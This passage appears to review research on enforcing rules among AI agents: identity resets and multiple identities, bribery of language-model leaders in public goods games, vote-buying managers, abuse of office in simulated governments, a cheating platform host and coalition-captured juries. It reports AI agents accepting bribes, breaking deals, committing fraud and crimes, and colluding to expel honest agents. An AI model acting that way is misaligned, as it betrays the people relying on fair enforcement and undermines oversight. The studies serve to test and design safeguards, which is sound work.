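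EscRepVote has this problem because its formula gives every new agent a reputation of 2/3. The accuser in the earlier example triggered four checks in 14 rounds, but with a new identity each round it would trigger 14, as many as under Checked. The platform could start newcomers at a lower score, but then it would also ignore honest newcomers. Ye and Steinhardt's simulations avoid the problem because removed agents cannot return. Likewise, firms suspended under the governance graph could not re-enter the market under another name.

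An agent with a new identity may even have an advantage over one with a good record. Tewolde and colleagues found that models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when reputation is enough to keep an agent honest. In the model, an agent gains by cheating if it can take more at once than it would lose by starting again under a new identity. For example, an agent with a good reputation might earn $10 a week, while a new identity would earn nothing for five weeks before catching up. Starting again would lose the agent $50, so it would gain by cheating whenever it could take more than that. If it could rebuild its reputation in one week, it would gain by taking anything above $10. A good reputation also attracts bigger jobs, which increases both what the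 agent would lose by starting again and what it could steal.

One remedy is a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. A $100 deposit would raise the threshold in the example from $50 to $150. Deposits work even if nobody knows who controls the agent, but Gatta and colleagues note that they also make honest work more expensive, which can reduce the effort an agent puts into it.

Splitting, where one controller runs many identities at the same time, is a separate problem. *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Fernandez, 2026) proves that when a system rations a shared resource, a rule that ignores who controls each agent cannot guarantee controllers fair shares, since anyone can get more by registering more agents. In the paper's simulation, a controller with eight identities among four honest agents took 67 percent of the resource, twice its fair share. Limiting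 each controller instead of each agent held that controller's share to 33 percent, however many identities it added.

Fernandez's result concerns access, but the same arithmetic applies to votes and accusations. Eight identities in a group of 12 are a majority and could vote to penalize any honest agent. The limit per controller works only if the platform can identify each agent's controller, which Fernandez assumes.

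### What persistent identity would require

Real registries do not yet provide that knowledge. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents and their reputations on blockchains. Most registered identities were placeholders without working agents, and people were using multiple identities to manipulate reputations on all three blockchains studied. The paper recommends accepting feedback only when it comes from a transaction that others can verify, and making influence more expensive as the stakes rise. Both measures would make it harder to produce fake reviews in bulk, but a controller could still pay for real transactions between its own agents.

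For sanctions to follow an offender, a platform would have to link each agent to a person or organization it can hold responsible, and keep that link when the agent changes its name or model. The penalty would then fall on the same controller whether or not the altered agent counts as new. Registration alone would not be enough. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that hundreds of copies of an agent can run at once with the same credential and inflate a vote or a reputation. To prevent this, the platform would have to tie each credential to one running copy, probably with the help of secure hardware.

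Linking agents to people also creates a privacy risk, because it records who is doing what. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity system designed for China that tries to limit this risk. Each agent has a permanent public identifier, but one government agency holds people's identities and another holds the links to their agents. Neither agency alone can name an agent's owner, and an investigator needs a separate legal order for each. A platform could penalize the public identifier without learning who the owner is. To stop owners from spreading their activity across many agents, the platform would also need to know which identifiers share an owner. The agency that holds the links could in principle confirm this without revealing a name.

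## Bribed and overly harsh enforcers in a public goods game

Registering agents helps an enforcer penalize the right offender, but the offender can still bribe the enforcer. In *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, Muthukrishna (2018) describes an experiment in which he and three colleagues gave people this option. Language-model agents have since played a similar game. Leaders running one model were lenient toward agents that offered them money. Leaders running another were rarely offered money, but they set fines so badly that the group lost much of what it gained from cooperating.

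### When people could bribe the punisher

In the human experiment, published in 2017, 274 participants in Canada played a public goods game in groups of four to seven. Each player received 10 points a round. Each round, a lottery picked a new leader, who could punish the others using a fixed tax. In the bribery version, members could also offer the leader some of their points. For each member, the leader could either punish, accept the offer or do nothing, so a member whose bribe was accepted could not be punished.

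Contributions fell by 25 percent when bribery was possible, or about 1.4 points per player each round. After players contribute, a leader earns nothing by punishing but keeps any bribe it accepts. The briber can also gain. Suppose there are five players and each contributed point returns 0.3 points to everyone. A member who contributes 10 points gets 3 back and so loses 7, while the leader also gets 3. If the member instead contributes nothing and gives the leader 4 points, the member loses 4 and the leader gains 4. Compared with contributing, the bribe leaves the leader 1 point better off, the member 3 points better off, and the other three players 3 points worse off each.

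Strong leaders could take 3 points from a member for each point of tax spent, while weak leaders could take only 1. The odds of accepting a bribe were about twice as high for strong leaders. Extra power helps a leader sustain cooperation when there is no bribery, but when members can offer bribes, it also gives them more reason to do so.

Muthukrishna and his colleagues then tested two kinds of transparency. Partial transparency showed everyone how much the leader had contributed. Full transparency also showed each member's contribution and offer, without names, and how the leader responded. The table gives the effects on contributions, converted from the paper's standardized estimates into approximate points per round.

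| Return per point | Leader | Allowing bribery | Adding partial transparency | Adding full transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Weak | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| 0.3 | Strong | −1.7 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| 0.6 | Weak | −1.3 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 0.6 | Strong | −1.9 | +0.4 | +1.0 |

Full transparency helped in three of the four settings, and with strong leaders and a low return it reversed almost all of the loss caused by bribery. Transparency did harm only with weak leaders and a low return, where partial transparency lowered contributions by a further 0.3 points.

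Muthukrishna argues that transparency shows people what others are doing, which discourages bribery only if they already think bribery is wrong. Otherwise, it may just show them how much to pay. But partial transparency never revealed bribes, so members could not have learned the price from it. More likely, they saw leaders contributing little and did the same, knowing that a weak leader could not punish them much.

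People who had grown up in more corrupt countries were somewhat more willing to accept bribes as leaders, so the rules of the game did not fully determine how people behaved. The rules did not fully determine how AI models behaved either.

### The game with language-model agents

*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) adapted the game for groups of five agents running either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5, which are small, cheap models. One agent was the leader for all 15 rounds. Every agent received 10 new points a round, and members could put them in the pool or offer them, with a short private note, to the leader or to each other. The leader accepted or rejected the offers it received and then decided whom to fine. Fined points disappeared. Unlike the human leaders, an AI leader could take a bribe and still fine the briber, so any leniency was its own choice.

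Baltaji and Varshney ran 4,320 games, 20 for each combination of these conditions:

- The model was GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5.
- Each contributed point returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to every player.
- The leader had a standard budget for fines or one three times as large.
- The leader's instructions were to maximize its own earnings, to maximize the group's earnings as well, or to put the group first if the two conflicted.
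- Payments were impossible, possible, or possible with a scripted free rider in the group. The free rider never contributed and offered the leader one point every round.
- Past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's responses and fines were either private or visible to everyone.

The table shows the group's average earnings per round. The first number in each cell is for private games and the second for games with disclosure. A group earns 50 points if nobody contributes and the leader fines nobody. If everyone contributes everything, it earns 125 on average across the three returns.

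| Model and leader's priority | No payments | Payments possible | Paying free rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, own earnings | 92.5 / 98.4 | 84.7 / 78.5 | 72.2 / 61.2 |
| Luna, own and group | 84.8 / 88.6 | 79.7 / 78.5 | 66.7 / 58.5 |
| Luna, group first | 97.2 / 98.3 | 91.8 / 90.0 | 74.7 / 72.1 |
| Haiku, own earnings | 83.3 / 81.8 | 73.7 / 76.5 | 60.7 / 58.0 |
| Haiku, own and group | 75.1 / 74.1 | 72.4 / 73.0 | 60.2 / 56.5 |
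| Haiku, group first | 65.6 / 70.0 | 63.2 / 69.0 | 61.5 / 56.2 |

In every row, groups earned most when payments were impossible. Allowing payments lowered earnings in Luna groups by 5.5 to 8.4 percent in private games and by 8.4 to 20.2 percent with disclosure. In Haiku groups the drop was statistically significant only when the leader's sole goal was its own earnings.

The scripted free rider then reduced Luna groups' earnings by another 15 to 19 percent in private games and 20 to 26 percent in games with disclosure. Under all three instructions, the groups lost more than one member's missing contributions would explain.

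### Leaders that went easy on bribers

Luna leaders gave much smaller fines to free riders who had offered a payment. The table shows the average fine in private games without the scripted free rider.

| Leader's priority | Free rider offered nothing | Free rider offered a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Own earnings | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Own and group | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Group first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

A member who withholds all 10 points gains 7, 5 or 3 points, depending on the return. A fine of 7.7 is therefore enough to deter free riding at all three returns, while a fine of 1.8 is too low at any of them. Leaders instructed to consider the group still fined bribers less, and their fines were so low that, on average, members gained by free riding even without a bribe. Luna groups with a group-first leader still earned slightly more than those with a self-interested leader, although their members contributed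 less. The group-first leaders probably contributed more themselves and destroyed fewer points in fines.

Fines could be much lower with even the smallest bribe. In games with the scripted free rider, leaders focused on their own earnings fined free riders 6.5 points when offered no bribe and 1.2 points when offered the minimum of one point.

These comparisons do not prove that bribes caused the leniency, because members chose whether to make an offer and may have been more likely to bribe leaders that already seemed lenient. The scripted free rider made its offer regardless of the leader, which makes this explanation less likely. A better test would add an identical free rider that offered nothing.

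In private games, members that offered a bribe and escaped a fine continued to bribe and free ride 75 to 83 percent of the time. When the leader rejected a bribe, the member contributed 1.2 to 2.9 points more in the next round. This suggests that a leader could restore some cooperation just by refusing bribes.

But bribery doesn't explain all of the damage. When leaders focused on their own earnings, allowing payments in private games reduced members' contributions by 16.5 percent in Luna groups and 16.1 percent in Haiku groups, although Haiku members hardly ever offered the leader anything. Offers were also rare in private Luna games. When the scripted free rider was present, the other members offered an average of at most 0.05 points a round, and because offers had to be whole points, no more than one member in twenty made an offer in a typical round. Members may have contributed less partly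 because they could now send points to each other, or because these leaders raised their fines by about a quarter in both models.

### Fines that cost more than they gained

Haiku leaders had a different problem. On the rare occasions when a member offered a payment, they usually fined it at least as heavily as the others. But they were poor at judging how much punishment the group could afford. In this game,

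group earnings = 50 + (5 × return per point − 1) × total contributions − total fines

At a return of 0.3, each contributed point adds only half a point to the group's earnings, so a 6-point fine must lead to 12 extra points of contributions for the group to break even. At a return of 0.7, each contributed point adds 2.5 points, so the same fine needs to lead to only 2.4 extra points. The best fine therefore depends on how much cooperation adds to the group's earnings and on whether the offender, or anyone watching, will change its behaviour.

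The scripted free rider never changed its behavior, so fining it could help only by deterring others. In private games where Haiku leaders were focused on their own earnings, adding this free rider lowered the group's earnings by 13 points a round. Its missing contributions account for about 8 of those points. The other members contributed as much as before, and the leader's contributions did not change significantly, so extra fines probably account for most of the remaining 5.

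Telling Haiku leaders to put the group first lowered contributions and earnings in the simplest version of the game, which had no payments and no disclosure. Members contributed 2.1 points under these leaders and 6.2 under leaders that considered only themselves. The group earned 65.6 points instead of 83.3. A likely reason is that a fine lowers the group's earnings immediately, while any increase in contributions comes later, so a leader trying to protect those earnings may fine too little.

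Adding the free rider did not significantly lower earnings in the group-first Haiku leaders' private games. Baltaji and Varshney take this as evidence that the leaders judged their fines well, but these groups were already earning only 63.2 points, so they had little cooperation to lose.

A fixed rule such as Andreoni and Gee's hired gun would make bribery pointless, because its formula ignores bribes. But it would also keep fining an agent that never contributed, even if the fines changed nobody's behaviour. A developer would need a way to suspend or remove such an agent instead.

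### Why disclosure made things worse

Disclosure did little harm when payments were impossible. Luna groups earned 1 to 6 points more with it, and Haiku groups earned between 1.4 points less and 4.4 points more. When payments were possible, earnings with disclosure were 7.3 percent lower in Luna groups whose leaders cared only about themselves and 9.1 percent higher in Haiku groups whose leaders put the group first. Earnings did not change significantly in the other four cases.

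The Haiku groups may have improved because members contributed more when they could see what others gave and whom the leader fined. Exposing bribes was probably not the cause, since members hardly paid any and earnings rose by a similar amount when payments were impossible.

When the paying free rider was present, disclosure lowered earnings by 4.5 to 15.2 percent in five of the six cases. In the sixth, Luna groups with group-first leaders, earnings fell by 3.5 percent, which could have been due to chance.

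The two models seem to have reacted to different parts of the disclosed history. Luna members could see a player contribute nothing, pay one point and receive little punishment. Their offers to leaders rose 9- to 16-fold, though from a very low level. Contributions roughly halved under two of the three instructions.

With disclosure, Haiku members did not start bribing their leaders, but they contributed less than in private games: 17 percent less when the leader cared only about itself and 38 percent less when it put the group first. In private games, they could work out the total contribution from their own payoff but could not see that one player never contributed. With disclosure, they could see this, and some may have decided to stop subsidizing that player.

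Baltaji and Varshney disclosed contributions, offers and fines together, so it is unclear which of these changed members' behaviour. They suggest testing selective disclosure. Members also could not act on evidence against a corrupt leader, because they had no way to appeal its decisions or replace it. Sending the full record to someone who can overrule or replace the leader, while showing members less of it, might expose bribery without advertising it to them.

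### Managers that trade favours for votes

Leaders can also offer favours to the agents they govern. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of five agents with an elected manager who could fine or reward the others. The groups held elections every five rounds, and candidates could message voters privately.

When the job was unpaid, only agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus offered private deals. When it paid a salary of 5 tokens a round on top of the usual 20, agents running three other models did too.

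| Model | Deal offers without salary | Deal offers with salary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are offers per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round). They overstate corruption because the category includes some harmless messages. For example, a Claude candidate promised to reward agents that cooperated and asked for the recipient's vote, and a Qwen agent offered to contribute 10 tokens if the recipient did the same. Groups managed by Claude also earned the most, so Claude's deals did not obviously hurt them.

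Agents fulfilled only 18 percent of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from vote to reward. Voters broke 39 percent and managers broke 33 percent. Incumbent managers lost none of the 27 elections in groups running a single model and only 4 of the 48 in mixed groups.

Transparency worked better here than in the bribery game. Agents running Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke no promises about their contributions when everyone could see whom the manager punished and why. When the manager punished anonymously, they broke between 2.0 and 4.3 percent. Qwen agents broke about 21 percent either way. Workers in this game could see punishments, the reasons for them and the total contributed, but not each agent's contribution, so no public record showed a particular agent free riding unpunished. This fits the case for selective disclosure, although the differences are small and each condition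 had only a few runs.

The paper also reports that a manager raised the share of Grok agents that contributed at all from 16 to 100 percent. But the agents in the managed groups could also talk to each other. Public messages alone raised that share to 95 percent, so the manager's power to punish may have added little.

### Abuse of office in simulated governments

Agents with authority may have many ways to misuse it besides taking bribes. Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, had agents play the institutions of a government, such as a treasury, a parliament and a court. They compared three government structures, each with 21 to 28 agents. One concentrated power in the executive, one had an elected parliament and a mixed economy, and one separated powers much like the US federal government. Another language model read the transcripts and flagged abuses.

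The table shows the share of runs with at least one case of bribery, theft, fraud, favouritism or a similar abuse.

| Model | Concentrated power | Elected parliament | Separated powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

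Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, at least for models that do not fail almost every time. But excluding the models that nearly always fail also removes the largest differences between models. Under an elected parliament, the rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent across models, and changing the structure did not shift any single model's rate by that much.

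The table also gives little evidence that separating powers works as a safeguard, since Claude agents did worst under that structure. With only 8 to 12 runs in each cell, even the gap between 10 and 60 percent is uncertain. The structures differed in their institutions, economies and number of agents, so the results can't be attributed to any single feature.

The study may exaggerate abuses because it counts a whole run as corrupt if the judge flags a single segment. There were 28,112 segments, or roughly 156 per run. If the judge wrongly flagged one segment in 200, independently each time, more than half of clean runs would count as corrupt. When people checked 200 segments, they disagreed with 18 percent of the judge's flags and also found corruption it had missed.

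The paper reports that simple safeguards reduced the risk in some settings, but its table of planned safeguard tests lists every test as not run. The paper does not show whether banning private messages or transfers would have helped.

### What small models in short games can show

The bribery games show that an AI leader can favour agents that pay it without being told to be corrupt, and that telling it to put the group first may not prevent this. The games did not measure how often stronger models would do the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* page compares Luna to the "nano" models of earlier GPT-5 families, and Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page recommends larger models for complex work. A more capable leader might set better fines, but it might also be better at hiding a bribe. Cheap models are still worth testing as enforcers because developers may choose them to check large numbers of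 transactions.

Short games can make punishment look less worthwhile than it is. At a return of 0.3, if a 6-point fine persuades a member to contribute one more point each round, the loss from the fine takes 12 rounds to recover. In a 15-round game, only losses from fines in the first few rounds can be recovered. An enforcer that works for months could recover the loss many times over if the member kept contributing.

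Agents may also respond to repetition differently from people, so AI groups may not follow the same course as human ones. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, people's contributions fell over ten rounds, while those of Qwen 2.5 models stayed level or rose. This pattern does not hold for every model or game, since Luna members changed their behaviour after the leader accepted or rejected a bribe.

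*Artificial Institutions* (2026) found that rules about communication, information and the order of moves can change a group's behavior even when the agents and their payoffs stay the same. Baltaji and Varshney used a permanent leader and a free rider that never adjusted its offer, and all the other agents in a group ran the same model. A leader facing different models, or a free rider that raised its bribe after each fine, might behave differently. Their main results also combine both levels of leader power, so they do not show whether stronger AI leaders are more open to bribery, as stronger human leaders were.

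A developer can run a similar test on its own enforcer before giving it real authority. The test should include two free riders that are identical except that one offers the enforcer a payment. It should measure the difference in their fines and how the fines affect the group's total earnings.

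## Who controls the enforcers: a dishonest host and captured juries

The leaders in Baltaji and Varshney's bribery game could take payments before setting fines, but they could not change the record of who had contributed. A company that hosts other people's agents could often alter such a record. It may run the software that blocks forbidden actions, keep the only log and rule on complaints, while its own agents compete with everyone else's. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested what happens when such a host cheats in *Guardrails Between Agents*, using a simulated town of ten agents that all ran the same Grok model from xAI.

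### A town where crime had no consequences

The town re-creates an earlier simulation by the company Emergence AI. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten language-model agents in a town with more than 40 locations for 15 days. The agents had over 120 tools for moving, talking, working and attacking one another, and they had to keep up their energy to survive. At the town hall, they could pass laws or sanction an agent if 70 percent of those present agreed. They could also report crimes at a police station, but the reports had no effect, because Emergence AI wanted to see whether agents would follow rules that nobody enforced.

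Five versions of the town differed only in the model that ran the agents. The crime counts come from Emergence AI's project web page, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, except for Claude's, which comes from Fortune (2026).

| Model | Crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | Largely stable democracy |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All ten agents died |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All ten died within about four days |
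| Mixed models | 352 | Seven died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | All ten survived |

Crime rates do not explain which agents survived. The Gemini agents committed the most crimes and all lived, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed almost none and all died. Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined the published logs and concluded that agents seemed to die from lack of energy, not from attacks. A police force therefore probably would not have saved the Grok town.

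The ranking of models is also uncertain. Emergence AI says it ran each version several times with similar results and published one representative run, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues count a single run per model. In their re-creation, three runs with identical rules and no enforcement produced between 0 and 33 crimes each.

### Refusing an act or punishing it afterwards

Emergence AI has not released the software behind its town, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt it from the published prompts, agent profiles and logs. Their version was smaller, with 39 tools and runs of two or three simulated days. They chose Grok as a hard case because the original Grok town had been so violent. They counted as a "crime" any successful use of the four tools that let an agent punch or intimidate another, steal its credits or set fire to a building. Most crimes were intimidation.

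The study compares two ways of enforcing a rule. Under prevention, software checks each action before it takes effect and blocks any that the rules forbid. Under deterrence, the action goes ahead, but a victim or witness can report it, and the offender is fined points if the report is proven. Unlike a fine, prevention works even on an agent that doesn't care about losing points.

The researchers tested deterrence with two standards of proof. In one, a correct report succeeded only as often as police in New South Wales, Australia, resolve that type of crime, from 6.5 percent for arson to 48.6 percent for intimidation. In the other, every action left a digitally signed entry in a record, so a correct report always succeeded. The table totals five runs of each arrangement and lists one agent, Anchor, separately from the other nine.

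| Arrangement | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine | Reports proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 152 | 39 | 0 of 3 |
| Sanctions, uncertain proof | 249 | 18 | 17 of 43 |
| Sanctions, proof from the record | 251 | 9 | 11 of 11 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | none filed |

Refusal stopped 37 attempted crimes, 36 of them by Anchor. Sanctions did not reduce the total number of crimes, but the other nine agents committed fewer when sanctions were in place, and the fewest when proof was certain. Those differences are tentative because results varied so much between runs. They may also reflect the agents' instructions, which accurately gave the likelihood that a report would succeed.

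A record alone does not have this effect. In an earlier set of runs, when every action was signed but none was refused or punished, there were an average of 8.7 crimes per run, compared with 12.3 without signatures. That difference is small given how widely the runs varied.

Prevention also has gaps. When the researchers allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run used up the quota for intimidation and moved on to punching. Blocking one harmful tool may lead agents to use another. The software also checks only which tool an agent uses and how, so it cannot detect lies in permitted messages.

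### Why sanctions did not stop Anchor

Agents in these runs had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and few did. Hyland-Wood and colleagues therefore reran both sanction arrangements and let agents report from anywhere. Agents then reported about a third of crimes. With the signed record, 92 percent of reports succeeded, compared with 42 percent without it. Runs with the record also had fewer crimes in four of five matched pairs.

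Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions but kept committing crimes. Sanctioned agents typically committed their next crime one simulated hour later. Anchor committed 86 percent of the crimes in this study, 90 percent in the previous one and all of them in the study of cheating hosts.

Part of the explanation is that agents still gained more from intimidation than they could expect to lose. By the researchers' rough calculation, an act of intimidation gained an agent 80 points of influence, which raised its pay for work, and a proven report took away 210. With a third of crimes reported, the expected loss was about 69 points if proof was certain and 34 if it was not. To make intimidation unprofitable, agents would have had to report 38 percent of cases if proof was certain, or 78 percent if it was not. The researchers therefore never tested Anchor with a penalty that would have deterred an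 agent interested only in points.

A heavier penalty might not have worked either. Anchor's profile instructed it to create conflict, including physical confrontations, and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more conflict instead of a loss. Crime also did not clearly fall when the researchers removed the benefits of influence. Stopping an agent with such instructions requires taking away its ability to offend. The sanctions left Anchor in the town with all its tools. Suspending it or removing its crime tools would have stopped it regardless of what it wanted.

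Reporting was also risky, because in these ten runs sanctioned agents committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. The alpha male macaque met no aggression in about 100 interventions because the others knew how strong he was, but an ordinary agent that reports a violent one has no such protection. Refusal avoids this problem because it needs no reports.

### What a cheating host could do

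In the earlier studies, one honest program checked every action and judged every report. For the last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations. Organisation C owned Anchor and three other agents, while A and B owned three each. In every arrangement, the rules banned all four crimes, and agents could report any that got through.

In the central arrangement, Organisation C hosted the platform. It ran the software that refused crimes, kept the only log and judged the reports. In half of the central runs it did this honestly, and in the other half it cheated in three ways:

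- It let its own agents' crimes go ahead.
- It deleted those crimes from the log.
- Every four simulated hours, one of its agents falsely accused a random agent from A or B of intimidation.

In the shared arrangement, each organisation ran its own copy of the rules and the record. An action took effect only if every organisation other than the agent's own accepted it, and no organisation could judge an accusation against its own agents. Organisation C behaved honestly in half of these runs and attempted the same three cheats in the other half. The table shows totals over five runs of each kind.

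| Who checks actions and reports | Crimes | Attempted crimes refused | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest central host | 0 | 69 | none filed |
| Cheating central host | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| All organisations, none cheating | 0 | 88 | none filed |
| All organisations, C cheating | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

An honest host did as well as the shared record. When the host cheated, Anchor committed 71 crimes. Agents made 42 complaints about Anchor's side, and the host upheld none of them. It upheld all 55 of its own false reports, and each led to a sanction against an innocent agent. With the shared record, C's copy approved crimes by C's agents 79 times, but A's and B's copies rejected every one.

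These results follow almost directly from the design. The researchers wrote the cheating into the host's software, so the study does not measure how often an AI model or a company would choose to cheat. It shows how much damage a dishonest host can do, and it shows that the shared system worked as intended against three specific cheats. Two of the researchers designed the CoordX protocol, which provides the shared record, and all three designed the system of rules that runs on it. They tried to limit the effect of this conflict of interest by registering their plans in advance and publishing their code, data and every run. All the agents ran on the same model, so the results on sanctions may not hold for other models.

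### What the shared record still has to trust

The shared arrangement protects an organisation only if others check honestly. When C falsely accused an agent from A, the honest copy at B found no such crime. If B and C had colluded, A's agent could have lost its case. A group of three can therefore cope with one cheat, but two cheats can use the same rules to harm the third member.

Requiring everyone's approval also gives every organisation a veto, so a dishonest one could block its competitors' legitimate actions and stop their work. Organisation C never tried this, because its script applied the rules honestly to A's and B's actions. A platform could require only a majority's approval, but then a dishonest majority could approve its own violations.

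The town's software also always waited for the other organisations to approve an action before carrying it out, and the agents had no way to attack the software or the protocol. In a real market, a bank or a cloud company may carry out the action, and a shared record is of little use if that company ignores it.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not test a compromise in which one company hosts the platform but others keep copies of the log. The copies would not have prevented Anchor's crimes, but they would have exposed the deletions and shown that the reports were false. That may be enough when victims can recover their losses afterwards, but someone has to be able to refuse an irreversible act, such as leaking a secret, before it happens.

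### Agents that kept complaining

Hyland-Wood and colleagues had expected agents from A and B to lose faith in the cheating host and stop reporting crimes. Instead, their complaints rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second, while the crimes against them rose only from 11 to 21. They also did not retaliate, attempting 5 crimes against C's agents under the cheating host and 6 under the honest one. No agent proposed removing any of C's agents, even though removing Anchor would have ended the crimes.

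The researchers conclude that current agents cannot be relied on to notice or correct a dishonest host. But the experiment gave the agents little chance to do so. Their instructions stated that a reported crime "is proven from the record", which was false under the cheating host, and the runs lasted only two simulated days. Even if the agents had noticed the cheating, a vote to remove one of C's agents might have failed. If the re-created town kept the original 70 percent rule and all ten agents were present, the six from A and B would have needed a vote from one of C's agents.

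Even a successful vote would not have removed the host, because the host was a company, not one of the agents. The people in Gross and colleagues' experiment could take back the power they had given to a punisher, and a macaque's power depends partly on how others judge its strength. A host has power because it owns the software, so the agents it governs cannot take that power away. The agents' owners could move to another platform, but that is harder if most of their customers stay on the old one.

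### Juries captured by a large bloc

Letting the agents make the decisions would avoid dependence on one host, but a group of agents can then capture the jury. *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, which Google DeepMind posted on 4 December 2026, tested this, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026). A population of 100 agents, most running Gemini 4 models, worked on 71 mathematical conjectures and added their proofs to a shared library. The conjectures were written in Lean, a language in which software can check whether a proof is valid. The researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 sets of conditions.

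Without tools for governing themselves, agents produced a library in which 44 to 50 percent of the proofs were fraudulent. In the tested runs with those tools, they retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and sanctioned no honest agent. Nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another. Unlike the fines in the Grok town, expulsion stops an offender that does not care about penalties.

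The system broke down when dishonest agents coordinated. A bloc of about half the population could take over juries of peers and use them to expel honest agents. Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeover better. The police juries are closest to policing by a few, but the independent juries' resistance suggests that a permanent police force is not the only remedy. Mathematics is also a favourable setting, because jurors can check a disputed proof with software. They would find it harder to agree on whether an advertisement is deceptive.

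### Why a bloc of half the population matters

Juries drawn from the population become vulnerable when the dishonest share of that population is near one half. Suppose a lottery picks jurors from a large population, a majority decides, and all dishonest jurors vote as a bloc. The table gives the chance that the bloc controls a particular jury.

| Dishonest share of the population | Jury of 5 | Jury of 15 |
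|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |

Larger juries are less likely to be captured while honest agents are in the majority. Jury size makes no difference when exactly half the agents are dishonest, and when more than half are, a larger jury is more likely to be captured. Expulsions can also push the dishonest share past one half. If half of 100 agents are dishonest and captured juries expel ten honest ones, the dishonest bloc's share rises to 56 percent, which makes the next jury easier to capture. Honest juries would lower that share by expelling members of the bloc, so an evenly divided population could end up under either side's control.

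A smaller bloc can succeed by trying repeatedly. With 30 percent of the population, it controls a jury of five only 16 percent of the time. But if it can accuse the same honest agent before ten separate juries, it has an 83 percent chance of controlling at least one of them. A rule against retrying the same accusation would prevent this, as long as the bloc could not invent a new one.

Requiring a unanimous verdict makes it harder to convict both innocent and guilty agents. With the same 30 percent bloc and a jury of five, the chance that dishonest jurors fill every seat falls to 0.2 percent. However, the chance that at least one juror is dishonest and can block the conviction of another bloc member is 83 percent.

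If jurors come from outside the population, the bloc's size no longer directly determines how much of the jury it controls. The weak point is then how they are appointed. In a lottery among the population, a bloc with 51 percent of the members wins about half the seats, but if the population elects each outside juror by majority vote, the same bloc can choose every juror. A fixed police jury can also be controlled with fewer bribes. Bribing three of its five members is enough to control every case, whereas a briber facing a new random jury each time would need to bribe about half the population to have an even chance of controlling a given case.

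### Dividing the enforcer's powers

The cheating host did so much damage partly because it controlled the software that refuses crimes, the log and the judging. If it had controlled only the software, it could have let Anchor's attacks through, but they would still have been logged, and an honest judge could have imposed sanctions. If it had controlled only the log, it could have deleted records of crimes but not allowed the crimes themselves. Giving these jobs to separate bodies limits what one dishonest body can do, unless they collude. Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran all three cheats together, so their results do not show which power was the most dangerous to combine with the others.

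In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a separation of powers for agents with different owners. Agents write the rules as smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a public blockchain. Software carries out work within those rules, and people judge disputes. Each agent has a registered human owner, who receives the rewards and sanctions for what it does. Agents can decide on budgets and deadlines, but people set the rules for evaluating agents, so agents cannot vote to lower the threshold at which the software freezes a suspect.

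The three branches have access to different information. The agents that write the rules see performance data but not the internal state of the software doing the work. Human judges see the audit trail and voting records but cannot order either of the other branches to act. If the judges don't respond to a warning, the software can still freeze the suspicious work. This matters because people may take hours to review what agents do in seconds, but a wrong freeze would also last until someone reviewed it.

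The design still relies on a few trusted agents. Four kinds of "clerk" register identities, run debates, inspect the process and turn agreed rules into code. They cannot vote or hold a financial stake, and their actions can be audited. But a clerk that registers identities could admit many agents with the same owner, and one that briefs voters could leave out evidence against the side it favours. Ruan and Zhang leave elected clerks and an analysis of dishonest ones to future work. They also assume that most owners are reasonable, so the system, like a jury, is vulnerable to a captured majority.

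They registered a plan to test their theory with 50 to 1,000 agents sharing a pool of resources. Separation of powers needs such a test because Claude agents in Vedanta and Kumaraguru's simulated governments committed abuses most often under that structure. Many existing designs do little to spread power. Ruan and Zhang cite a survey of 52 systems of language-model agents, 68 percent of which made decisions by dictatorship or simple plurality voting.

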